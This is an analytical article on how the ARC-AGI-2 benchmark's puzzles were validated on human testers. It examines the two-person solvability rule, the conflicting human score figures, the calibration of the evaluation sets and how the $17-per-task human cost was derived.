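# How ARC-AGI-2 was calibrated on people, and what its $17-per-task human cost means

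## Why did ARC Prize test its puzzles on people?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles for measuring how well AI systems solve kinds of problems that are new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it on 24 March 2025. It is the second in a series of three benchmarks, or standard tests. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, uses the same kind of puzzle, and ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability.

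ARC Prize builds its benchmarks from puzzles that ordinary people are supposed to find easy, whereas many AI benchmarks consist of questions that experts find hard. To support the claim that people find its puzzles easy, the foundation paid about 400 members of the public to try candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2.

### What a task looks like

In each task, the solver sees typically two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair (the input) into the second (the output). The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing outputs for one or more new inputs. A grid can measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

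*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, illustrates the format with a public task, e3721c99. The task's grids contain coloured rectangles with holes in them and other shapes that also have holes. The rectangles work as a key. To colour a shape, the solver counts its holes and copies the colour of the rectangle with the same number. The solver isn't told that holes matter. They might first suspect size, position or outline, and have to drop those ideas when they don't fit the example pairs.

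At launch no leading AI reasoning system had solved this task, though at least two people had. ARC Prize (2025) reported that on puzzles of this type the systems tried symmetry and mirroring and identified which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as standing for something.

A solver gets two attempts at each test input and succeeds if either output is correct in every cell. Researchers call this pass@2. ARC Prize says it allows a second attempt because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so a solver needs two guesses to cover both readings, and others may contain ambiguities or mistakes that their makers overlooked. The same rule applies to people and AI systems.

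The benchmark has a public training set of 1,000 tasks, which range from very easy to very difficult and teach the basic ideas that the puzzles draw on. Systems earn their scores on three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each:

- The public set is open to anyone who wants to try out a system.
- The semi-private set supplies the scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The foundation doesn't publish these tasks, but it has to send them to AI companies' servers in order to test commercial models, so some may have leaked.
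- The private set decides the final results of the foundation's contests on the competition site Kaggle, and no outside party has seen it.

A task could enter an evaluation set only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts.

### "Easy for humans, hard for AI"

The idea behind these puzzles comes from a 2019 paper in which Chollet argued that AI researchers were confusing intelligence with skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a program skilled enough to beat every human at Go, but that skill doesn't show how well the program would cope with anything new. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. This means measuring how much ability a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much relevant experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks.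 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's overview of its benchmarks, keeps this definition and describes AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

If knowledge can substitute for intelligence, a fair test has to exclude knowledge as far as possible. ARC tasks therefore require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as understanding that objects persist and can be counted, and that patterns can be symmetrical. Children have most of this knowledge by about age four. The puzzles use no language, because a task in English would penalise people who don't read English and machines not trained on English text.

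Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, note that several ARC-AGI-1 tasks need logical operations such as AND and OR, which are not on Chollet's list of core knowledge. Some also use multiplication, which is on the list only if it includes everything that can be derived from addition. Still, the puzzles require far less prior knowledge than an exam in law or chemistry.

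ARC Prize compares machines with people because it considers the human mind the only proof we have that general intelligence can exist. A model that fails a doctoral-level exam may just lack the facts. Missing knowledge is a much weaker explanation when a model fails a puzzle that an ordinary person can do and that needs hardly any facts. That failure suggests the model can't yet do something the puzzle requires.

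In the launch post, ARC Prize defined its measure of AGI as the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI, and wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find a task left in that gap. Chollet had said much the same in December 2024. In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on the 2025 contest, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) quote his remark as a summary of their method.

The half of this criterion about AI is simple to check by running models on the puzzles and seeing which ones they fail. The other half is about people, and the foundation had very little evidence for it before ARC-AGI-2.

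### What was missing in ARC-AGI-1

Contest results for ARC-AGI-1 depended on a private set of 100 tasks. Two people had tried these tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but it is a poor guide to how the general public would do. Chollet and colleagues associate scores above 97% with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

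Outside researchers, most of whom recruited workers online, had tested people on the public tasks. An early study from New York University found human accuracy of 83.8%, but used only 40 of the easier training tasks. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), also from New York University, is the most complete study, covering all 400 training tasks and all 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

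The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most participants got five tasks, picked at random from one of the two sets, so that ten to twelve people worked on each task. They had three attempts and unlimited time for each task, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. They earned $10, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly chosen task and adequately described the solution in words.

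| Average share of tasks solved | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |

These averages are lower than the slogan "easy for humans" suggests. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of participants solved everything they were given and a sixth solved nothing. The figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a quarter of those participants dropped out before the end. The true three-attempt average for that set lies between 56% and 69%, depending on how one fills in the missing answers.

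LeGris and colleagues warn against reading much into the averages. These reflect how paid Mechanical Turk workers did at a certain rate of pay, and a different payment scheme or a broader sample could change them. They think it is more informative to look at whether anyone can solve a given task. People did very well by that measure, as 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one participant and over 90% were solved by at least three. ARC Prize's later two-person rule similarly counts how many people solved a task and ignores how many failed.

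ARC Prize's figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-1 also differ from those in H-ARC. Its launch post lists an average human score of 64.2%, in a table whose scores are supposed to reflect two attempts. That number matches H-ARC's three-attempt average; the two-attempt average was 60.2%. The solving times differ even more. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) states in *ARC-AGI-3* that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. Participants in H-ARC spent over four minutes per attempt on training tasks and over six and a half on evaluation tasks. They spent a good part of that time drawing the grids, but the researchers' rough estimate of thinking time alone, for tasks that people got right, is still more than a minute per attempt.

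The H-ARC study wasn't really enough for ARC Prize, because it covered only public tasks, and the results that mattered came from hidden ones. ARC-AGI-1's sets differed in difficulty, and AI systems had generally scored higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the private ones. The human score of 64% on the public tasks is therefore a poor guide to how people would do on the private ones.

This became awkward in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, and 88% with far more computing power. o3 scored well above the Mechanical Turk average but not above the two private testers, and there was no official human score for the tasks it had taken. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation therefore decided to test people itself, to get its own human baseline and to sort the tasks into evaluation sets of equal difficulty.

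### Does closing the gap prove anything?

Human testing can show that people solve the puzzles, but not that a machine that solves them is generally intelligent. Critics of the rationale have focused on this limitation.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed old tasks that programs had solved in a 2020 contest and wrote new ones around weaknesses it had noticed in current reasoning systems. A low score on such a test shows that people can do something the machine can't. A high score is less informative, because it shows only that those particular weaknesses are gone, and there may be others that nobody thought to test.

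Pfister and Jud, who work at Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted two earlier ARC contests, go further and argue that every ARC task is the same underlying problem. The solver has to combine operations from a small set into a rule. Because the example pairs include answers, a program can try huge numbers of combinations and check each candidate rule before submitting anything. They attribute o3's success to this method. Most problems outside the test don't come with such a set of operations or a way to check a solution in advance, and often the hard part is working out how to frame the problem.

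They wrote before ARC-AGI-2 came out, and the new benchmark addresses part of their complaint by removing tasks vulnerable to brute-force search. But it kept the old format, so a solver still knows in advance that there is a grid rule to find and can still test its guesses on the examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude at those puzzles.

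A related objection is that you can't tell from a score how a system earned it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) imagines developers who generate grid patterns in bulk and pay people to label the ones that fit core knowledge. If a system relied on those labels, part of its score would come from the labellers' work. ARC Prize has since found signs of a milder version of the problem. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the number codes that ARC files assign to colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data in training. They can't tell how much this helped it, or whether it was intentional.

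ARC Prize concedes that solving its puzzles doesn't prove a system is AGI. Chollet wrote in 2024 that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI". ARC Prize took the same position in a September 2026 post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, after that model had come close to a perfect score on the third benchmark in one of two test setups. The foundation defends the series as a whole. Each version is meant to expose the gap that remains at the time, and when AI systems close it, the designers look for the next one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, now that four contest teams have passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. The new benchmark is meant to test invention, with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.

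I think this is a good reply on behalf of any single benchmark, and a weaker one on behalf of the finish line.

 

If the designers fail to create a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for AI, AGI may have arrived, or the designers may have run out of ideas. The series also depends on each new version being easy for people, which becomes less obvious with each version. By the foundation's own figures, a typical task took a person 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, and many people would not call invention easy. Each version therefore needs its own evidence from human testers, and the value of that evidence depends on who the testers were and which puzzles the foundation kept.

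## How were the puzzles tested, and which were kept?

ARC Prize ran its human study in three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly at a venue in San Diego. In total, 407 people took part in 515 sessions of 90 minutes each, so some came more than once.

Chollet and colleagues describe the procedure in the ARC-AGI-2 paper. Up to 34 people sat in a conference room at a time, each working alone at a computer. They first filled in a short survey and followed a tutorial on the software, which had few controls. The organisers randomised the tasks, and most people worked through theirs in order, occasionally going back to one they had failed. Participants received a fee for taking part and a bonus for each task they solved.

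The participants tried 1,417 candidate tasks, which contained 1,848 test pairs (each a test input with its correct output). About two thirds of the tasks had one test pair, and most of the others had two. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at test pairs, or about 26 per session, and 8,277 of them (62%) succeeded. The 62% includes attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later rejected, so it isn't a human score on the finished benchmark.

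The median attempt at a test pair took 2.3 minutes. Chollet and colleagues also report an average of 2.7 minutes per completed task. Both figures are far below the five minutes per task that the foundation later gave in *ARC-AGI-3*. Counting whole tasks instead of test pairs explains only a small part of the difference, because tasks averaged 1.3 test pairs each.

### Who took part?

The survey asked about people's occupation, technical experience, programming, mathematics and puzzle solving, and about their problem-solving habits and state of mind on the day. None of the background traits had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the puzzles test general problem solving rather than specialised skill. The result counts against the suspicion that the puzzles favour programmers. With 407 people, the study would probably have detected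 a strong link between programming and accuracy, but it could have missed a weak one. The traits were also self-reported, and people sometimes misjudge their own mathematical ability.

Much less is known about how ARC Prize found these people. The paper describes them as volunteers from the general public with varied professional backgrounds, and ARC Prize said at launch that only 70% of those who registered turned up. A LessWrong forum post, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, criticizes the paper for not explaining the recruitment and adds that ARC Prize seems to call the participants "STEM Professionals" elsewhere. If that label is right, they were hardly a cross-section of the public. Either way, people who sign up for 90 minutes of paid puzzles and then turn up are not a random sample.

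### The two-person rule

ARC Prize tested more puzzles than it needed because adding puzzles to the study cost relatively little. Its staff and partners had written many of the candidates for ARC-AGI-2, and the rest were unused puzzles from earlier work on the series.

A candidate task advanced only if at least two people, working independently, had each "solved one or more sub-pairs within their first two attempts". The paper's rule is weaker than the usual summary that at least two people solved every task. "Sub-pair" seems to mean a test pair. For a task with one test pair, the rule and the summary are equivalent. But a task with two test pairs could pass if both people solved only the first, or if each solved a different one, so it could enter the benchmark without anyone having solved all of it.

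This matters for more than a third of the tasks in the public evaluation set, which have more than one test pair. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, counts 167 test pairs across the set's 120 tasks: 75 tasks have one pair, 43 have two and two have three.

ARC Prize's definition of solving a task is stricter. According to its *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page that accompanies the public tasks, a test-taker must produce the correct output for every test input. Every evaluation task may have met this standard too. Chollet and colleagues write that two outside testers "completed" every task in the three evaluation sets, which seems to mean whole tasks, but the chart they cite counts people who solved test pairs.

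The raw data may settle the question for some tasks. At launch, the ARC Prize Foundation promised to release the human results for the public tasks. Its testing policy now links to a human dataset for ARC-AGI-2 on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. If the dataset covers only public tasks, the question will remain open for the two hidden sets.

A second difficulty is that "attempt" seems to have two meanings. In the study's totals, an attempt is any view of a task that lasts more than five seconds, whether or not the person submits an answer. In the two-person rule it should mean a submitted answer, since ARC Prize says the rule matches the two guesses it gives AI systems, but the paper doesn't explain this change. If "first two attempts" meant the first two views, a participant might have submitted more than two answers. The page with the public tasks supports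 reading "attempt" as a submitted answer, since it allows two trials for people and AI alike, although a later line on the same page allows three. The paper also doesn't make clear whether all 8,277 successes came within two guesses.

### How AI systems score on the same tasks

AI systems get partial credit on tasks with several test pairs. Land explains that a system's score on a task is the share of test inputs it solves within two guesses each, so solving one of two earns half a point.

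Land's own solver, which combines several commercial models, fully solved 86 of the 120 public evaluation tasks and partly solved another 11. Partial credit raised its score from 71.7% to 76.1%. The official leaderboard must also give partial credit, because it lists the same solver at 72.9% on the semi-private set, and whole points on 120 tasks can produce 72.5% or 73.3% but nothing in between. The contest rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* average over all test outputs, which would give Land's solver 76.6% on the public tasks.

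The human and AI rules both allow two guesses, but they score half-solved tasks differently. An AI system that solves one of a task's two test pairs gets half the credit. If two people each solve just one pair, the task enters the benchmark and counts as fully solved in the human panel's 100%.

### How many people tried each task?

A task's chance of passing also depended on how many people tried it. Suppose one person in three can solve a given task. If two people try it, the chance that both succeed is 11%. With seven testers, the chance that at least two succeed is 74%, and with ten it is 90%.

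ARC Prize has given different figures for how many people tested each task. When they released the paper in May 2025, Chollet and colleagues wrote that about 9 to 10 participants had attempted each task on average. The paper gave no range until the January 2026 revision, in which they state that between 2 and 10 people attempted each of the final tasks. The first figure covers all the candidate tasks and the second only those that were kept, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. They still fit together oddly, because an average above nine with a maximum of ten would require nearly every task to have had nine or ten testers.

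The figure from May 2025 may count some people twice. It agrees with the study's totals if the 13,405 attempts are divided by 1,417 tasks, which gives 9.5. But these are attempts at test pairs, so a person who tried both pairs of a two-pair task counts twice. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs instead gives 7.3, which is probably closer to the average number of people who tried each puzzle and fits much better with a range of 2 to 10. The true number could be lower still if the study counted a return to an earlier puzzle as a new attempt. Estimating the average human score by dividing a task's solvers by its testers gives a noticeably higher result with seven testers than with nine or ten.

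Whether a puzzle passes also depends on who happens to try it. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of analogies that also uses the two-person measure, includes a puzzle based on Kepler's second law. Only one of the six people who tried it knew the law and solved it, so the puzzle fell short of the threshold. With another physics student in the group, it might have passed. This effect should be weaker for ARC puzzles because they don't depend on school physics, but a puzzle that needs an unusual idea can still pass or fail by luck.

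More than 300 candidate puzzles, over a fifth of those tested, failed the rule, according to the LessWrong post's reading of a chart in the paper. The designers were aiming for puzzles that people could solve, so their judgement was not a reliable substitute for testing. ARC Prize has kept the rejected puzzles and suggested, half-jokingly, that they could become an "ARC-AGI-2 Extreme".

### Making the evaluation sets equally hard

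ARC Prize calls the three evaluation sets "calibrated", a word it uses for two procedures. It uses the two-person rule to decide which tasks are solvable enough to keep, and difficulty matching to decide which set each one goes into.

To match the three sets, the foundation calculated the share of participants who solved all of each task's test pairs. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets.

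The purpose is to make scores on the public and hidden tasks comparable. A developer whose system gets 50% on the public tasks should be able to expect about 50% on the hidden ones. If the hidden score is much lower, the developer has probably tuned the system to the public tasks. With ARC-AGI-1, the hidden score might have been lower simply because the hidden tasks were harder.

ARC Prize goes further and describes the tasks as independent and identically distributed, as if it had drawn all three sets at random from one pool. Equal averages don't establish this, because a set of medium puzzles can have the same average as a set that is half very easy and half very hard. The foundation also didn't assign tasks at random. It preferred to put new tasks in the hidden sets, and tasks that had already been public stayed public. Each set's average comes from only about a thousand human attempts,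 so its margin of error is larger than the one-point difference the foundation allowed.

Sets that are equally hard for people aren't necessarily equally hard for AI either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* reports that the sets differ by less than one point "as measured by human & AI performance", but the paper explains only the human measurement.

The matching seems to work reasonably well in practice. Land's solver scored about three points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. Land had tuned it on the public set, and the semi-private run had unreliable servers and lacked some of the solver's coding tools, so differences between the tasks may account for little of the gap. In its testing policy, ARC Prize now treats public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 as agreeing if they are within three points, or about four tasks. For ARC-AGI-1, it allows a gap of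 ten points.

### Duplicates, errors and the training tasks

Reviewers also compared all the qualifying tasks to look for duplicates. They considered two tasks redundant if a single program would probably solve both, and settled doubtful cases by consensus. Keeping both would have rewarded a system twice for one idea. If one was public, it could also have shown how to solve the other.

The paper describes a final validation in two layers. The external layer checked that two outside testers had completed each evaluation task. This appears to restate the study's results rather than report new testing, because it rests on the same chart. The foundation examined further tasks internally, and a reviewer other than the task's author had to find the solution. ARC Prize corrected a few wrong cells that the checks found in the example grids. According to Chollet and colleagues, these errors had not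 stopped people from solving the tasks, since participants knew to ignore the stray cells.

ARC Prize tested the 1,000 public training tasks much less thoroughly. Some come from ARC-AGI-1 and others are new, and the set includes the tasks that most participants solved easily. ARC Prize didn't test every training task on people; the study excluded the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It also didn't calibrate the set's difficulty, and had little need to, because nobody's official score depends on this set.

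Some of the foundation's broader statements leave out this exception. Its guide says each task in the ARC-AGI-2 dataset was solved by at least two people, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes every ARC-AGI-2 task as "human-calibrated". Neither statement can be true of the whole training set, because the human evidence covers the 360 evaluation tasks and only some of the training tasks. The reported size of the training set also varies. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues list 400 training tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1, but the published dataset has 1,000.

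## Does the rule show that the puzzles are easy for people?

The two-person rule shows that some untrained people can solve each evaluation task, or at least part of it, not that most people can. Reported human scores measure different things. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists humans at 100%, but the foundation has also published averages between 60% and 75%, and an outside estimate is lower still.

### What each human score counts

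At launch, ARC Prize listed a human panel score of 100% and an average human score of 60% for ARC-AGI-2. The panel score is the share of tasks that at least two testers solved. According to a note under the table, both scores are for the semi-private set and allow two attempts. The study continued until May 2025, so later testing may have changed the average.

The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives two more figures, but their definitions have changed. In the original 2025 text, Chollet and colleagues write that on average 75% of the people who attempted a test pair solved it, and that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. In the January 2026 revision, Chollet and colleagues keep both numbers but define them in terms of attempts. The 75% is now the success rate "aggregating results by task", and the 66% is the share of all attempted test pairs that people solved.

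The change matters most for the 66%. Suppose one person solves 32 of 40 puzzles and another solves 4 of 10. Their scores are 80% and 40%, so the average test-taker scores 60%, but together they solve 36 of 50, or 72%. The 2025 text describes the first calculation and the revision describes the second. The second gives a higher figure when people who attempt more puzzles are also more accurate. If that was true in the study and the revised description is correct, the average test-taker scored below 66%, which would fit better with the 60% given at launch.

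The 75% probably includes many tasks that are not in the evaluation sets. People solved 62% of all the test pairs they attempted, including those in rejected tasks. About a fifth of the candidate tasks failed the two-person rule, and hardly anyone solved those. If testers tried them as often as the others, the success rate on the remaining four fifths must have been about 75%. But that group includes the tasks most people solved easily, which ARC Prize moved to the training set, so the average for the evaluation sets should be lower.

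The LessWrong post on the human baseline estimates that average from a chart in the paper. Its first version, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed*, counts about 4.3 solvers per task in the private set and divides by nine testers to get 48%. The updated version, from December 2025, counts about 4.8 solvers per task in the semi-private set and gets 53% or lower.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of testers. The post uses ARC Prize's figure of 9 to 10 per task. With the lower figure of 7.3, which avoids counting some people twice, the estimate is 66%. The solver counts are also rough. A difference of half a solver between the two hidden sets amounts to five or six percentage points, although ARC Prize says it matched the sets to within one point. The average score on the evaluation sets could plausibly be from about 50% to 66%, which includes the launch figure of 60%.

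| Figure | What it counts | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two testers solved | Evaluation sets |
| 75% | Success rate, averaged over tasks | Tasks that passed, probably including easy ones now in the training set |
| 66% | The average tester's success rate (2025 text), or the share of all attempted test pairs that people solved (2026 revision) | Unclear |
| 62% | Share of attempts at test pairs that succeeded | All candidates, including rejected tasks |
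| 60% | Average human score given at launch | Semi-private set |
| 53% or lower | Estimated solvers per task, divided by 9 to 10 testers | Semi-private set |

### Why the panel score is 100%

The panel's reported score is 100% because ARC Prize removed every task that would have lowered it. More than 300 of the 1,417 candidate tasks failed the two-person rule, so the panel's score on all the candidates was below 80%.

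The analogy benchmark *ARCANA* shows what this measure looks like when the puzzles that fail the rule are kept. Eighty undergraduates gave one answer to each puzzle they received, and 58% of their answers were correct. Yet 187 of the 200 puzzles were each solved by at least two people, for a panel score of 93.5%. The designers considered it reasonable to remove the other 13, as ARC-AGI-2 did with its failed puzzles, but kept them for variety. Removing them would have raised ARCANA's panel score to 100%, the same as ARC-AGI-2's, with no change in the students' answers.

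ARC Prize's launch table lists 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, but these figures don't show that the newer benchmark is easier. According to *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed*, the 98% was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The 100% combines the successes of many people, each of whom saw only a small part of ARC-AGI-2. At the median pace, one person would need more than six hours to get through the 167 test pairs in its public evaluation set.

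The launch post is unclear about whether the 98% is one person's score. ARC Prize labels it "at least 2 humans" and notes that the human scores for ARC-AGI-1 come from the public set, which would make it a panel score on different tasks. But it matches the score of the better of the two private testers, who scored 97% and 98%.

Those two results also show that 95 of ARC-AGI-1's 100 private tasks would have passed the two-person rule. One tester missed three tasks and the other missed two, but together they solved all 100, so they never missed the same one. ARC Prize would have discarded those five tasks, even though one of the only two testers had solved each of them.

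### How hard can a task be and still pass?

Suppose nine people try a task and each has the same probability *p* of solving it. The task fails the rule if nobody solves it or if exactly one person does. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^9. The chance of exactly one solver is 9*p*(1 − *p*)^8, because any of the nine could be that person. The chance of passing is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^9 − 9*p*(1 − *p*)^8.

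The table gives the results for nine testers, and for seven in case the lower estimate is right.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with nine testers | Chance of passing with seven testers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 15% |
| 20% | 56% | 42% |
| 30% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

With nine testers, a task that four out of five people fail is more likely than not to meet the rule. Even a task that nine out of ten people fail meets it almost a quarter of the time.

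The number of such tasks in ARC-AGI-2 depends on how many the designers wrote, and the rejections give some idea of that. If one person in ten could solve each of the 300 or so rejected tasks, about 90 equally hard tasks would have passed by luck. If the rejected tasks were mostly faulty and nobody could solve them, hardly any would have passed. Because the easiest puzzles went into the training set, any very hard ones that passed would be concentrated in the evaluation sets.

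Selection also makes hard tasks look easier than they are. If 20% of people can solve a task, an average of 1.8 out of nine testers will solve it. But such a task enters the benchmark only if at least two testers solve it, and those that enter average about 2.7 solvers, or 30%. For a task that half of people can solve, selection raises the average by less than one percentage point. ARC Prize could remove this bias by testing the selected tasks on new people and averaging only their results.

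### Why did people fail so many tasks?

Difficulty is the most obvious explanation. Chollet and colleagues say people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, whereas every ARC-AGI-2 task takes some deliberate thought. Many newer tasks combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed* suggests that some also require a lucky idea, which even a competent person may not reach by thinking longer. The large number of rejected puzzles supports this, since the designers presumably thought those were solvable too.

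The same post says some tasks might have two or three equally valid answers. A perfect solver would then get only 50% or 33% of those tasks right, and an average near 50% might be the best anyone could do. ARC Prize admits that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous.

However, the post's percentages assume a single guess. With two guesses, a solver who notices both readings of an ambiguous task will always get it right. If a task had three equally good readings, a perfect solver would get it right 67% of the time. Most tasks can't be like this, because AI systems have since scored 85% or more on the benchmark. Ambiguity may have hurt human testers who saw only one reading, but it probably explains a small part of the low average.

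The 90-minute limit is a more promising explanation. Participants earned a bonus for each solved task, so they could earn more by leaving a difficult puzzle to look for an easier one. They succeeded on 62% of attempts and typically spent 2.3 minutes on each, so by a rough calculation, two minutes on other puzzles would yield about half a solved puzzle. Spending two more minutes on a difficult puzzle therefore made financial sense only if they had a better than even chance of solving it in that time.

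The foundation saw this behaviour when it tested ARC-AGI-3 with a similar time limit and bonus. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a small group of participants rushed through the games, often abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions. The ARC-AGI-2 paper does not mention excluding sessions for this reason.

The recorded times suggest that most ARC-AGI-2 testers tried to solve the puzzles. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes and the median successful attempt took 2.2, so people didn't usually give up on a puzzle much sooner than they would have solved it. But they didn't persist for long. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, people with unlimited time spent over six and a half minutes per attempt on the evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which are supposed to be easier. More time would probably have raised the ARC-AGI-2 average, though perhaps not by much,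 because participants in that earlier study still solved only 60% of tasks within two attempts.

Careless mistakes may also have lowered the scores. *ARCANA* reports that a hand check of every answer found about 11% in which the participant had understood the rule but got a cell or two wrong. Counting these as correct raises the average from 58% to 69%, but the panel score only from 93.5% to 96%. ARC-AGI-2 also requires every cell to be right, although a second attempt gives people a chance to correct a slip.

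### Solvable or easy?

The defence of the two-person rule is that it was only meant to show that people can solve the tasks. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues conclude from the human study that people can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task "with no prior training". This does not imply that everyone can solve every task, or even that any single person can.

Two solvers are reasonable evidence for this limited claim. One correct answer might be a fluke, but two people are very unlikely to guess the same large grid. Their agreement with the official answer shows that someone can work it out from the examples. People's results also had no clear link to their backgrounds, which suggests that the solvers didn't need special training. The main weakness is that the rule's wording may let a task pass when people have solved only part of it.

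Giving people two attempts is also fair, because AI systems get two as well. With only one guess, some people would have failed ambiguous tasks that an AI system could solve on its second try.

This defence supports calling the puzzles solvable, but not calling them easy. The ARC Prize paper describes them as feasible for regular people, and the design principle is "easy for humans, hard for AI". A puzzle that two out of nine people solve is feasible, but most people would call it hard. On the benchmark's web page, Chollet and colleagues write that at least two people could "consistently" solve each selected problem. The rule doesn't show this, because each of those people may have solved the puzzle only once, while seven others failed.

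ARC Prize's main argument may only require that some people can solve the puzzles. If a few ordinary people can solve a puzzle without special knowledge and no AI system can, then AI systems lack some ability that those people have. But the argument doesn't work for comparing AI systems with people in general. An AI system that scores 70% has failed many tasks that some people can solve, but it has probably done better than the average tester.

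### Should there be an AI panel?

One online critic of the benchmark has proposed pooling the AI results as well. The human panel gets credit for a task if any two of its testers solve it, whereas each AI system is scored on its own. A fairer comparison would be between the human panel and an "AI panel" that gets credit for every task at least two systems solved.

Pooling results can raise a score considerably. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. This measure is looser than the two-person rule because a task counts even if only one entry solved it. The foundation took the 49% as evidence that almost half the tasks were vulnerable to brute-force search, not as an AI score.

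That is a sensible way to read a pooled result, and it applies to people too. The human panel's 100% confirms that each puzzle has a solution people can find. The average human score is a closer match for a single AI system's score, because it measures how well the people who took the test performed.

An AI panel would need a size limit. At most ten people tested each task, so a panel drawn from hundreds of AI systems would have an unfair advantage. Systems trained on similar data may also fail the same tasks, so pooling them may add less than pooling people. Even a well-designed AI panel would face tasks that the foundation selected because people could solve them and partly because AI systems failed them.

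### What changed in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with several levels and no instructions. The foundation kept the two-person rule but made it stricter. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a game qualifies only if at least two people complete every level on their first encounter with it, so partial solutions no longer count.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also reports how many people played and finished each of the 25 public games, and these counts show the same gap between the panel and the average player. At least two people finished each game, so the panel score is 100%, but only 145 of the 342 recorded plays (42%) were complete solutions. In 15 of the games, most players failed to finish, even though the foundation made the public games easier than the hidden ones. Many of the players who failed came close. In one nine-level game, only two of 14 players finished,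 but four others completed eight levels.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an AI system takes on each level with a human baseline. At first the baseline was the second-best human player's count on that level. After launch, ARC Prize switched to the median player's count, because one unusually efficient run could set too high a standard. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient player could make up for one poor level. It says the two changes together raised human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

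The new baseline is more typical, but it is the median only of the people who completed the level, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck. When three people complete a level, the median player is the second best, so the baseline stays the same. It also stays the same when only two complete it, because the foundation uses the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level, so the revision didn't change that level's baseline.

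## Where does the $17 come from, and is it a fair comparison with AI?

The $17 per task on the leaderboard is an average that ARC Prize worked out from payments to human testers. Testers received $115 to $150 for attending a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

Most of the money went on getting people to attend. Only 70% of those who registered turned up, and ARC Prize says it set its payments with attendance in mind. The people who stayed away presumably weren't paid, so they affected the average only by making a generous fee necessary. ARC Prize mentions no costs in the $17 other than these payments, so the figure seems to leave out the venue, the staff and the work of writing the puzzles.

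### Reconstructing the average

The launch post gives the payments and the $17 result but doesn't show the calculation. The reconstruction below uses the study totals from Chollet and colleagues' ARC-AGI-2 paper.

Testers solved 8,277 test pairs in 515 sessions, or about 16 per session. At 1.3 test pairs per task, that is about 12.3 tasks, worth $62 in bonuses. With the fee, an average session cost ARC Prize between $177 and $212. Testers attempted an average of 26 test pairs per session, or about 20 tasks, so the cost per task depends on whether one divides by tasks solved or tasks attempted.

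| Cost of a session divided by | With a $115 fee | With a $150 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 solved tasks | $14 | $17 |
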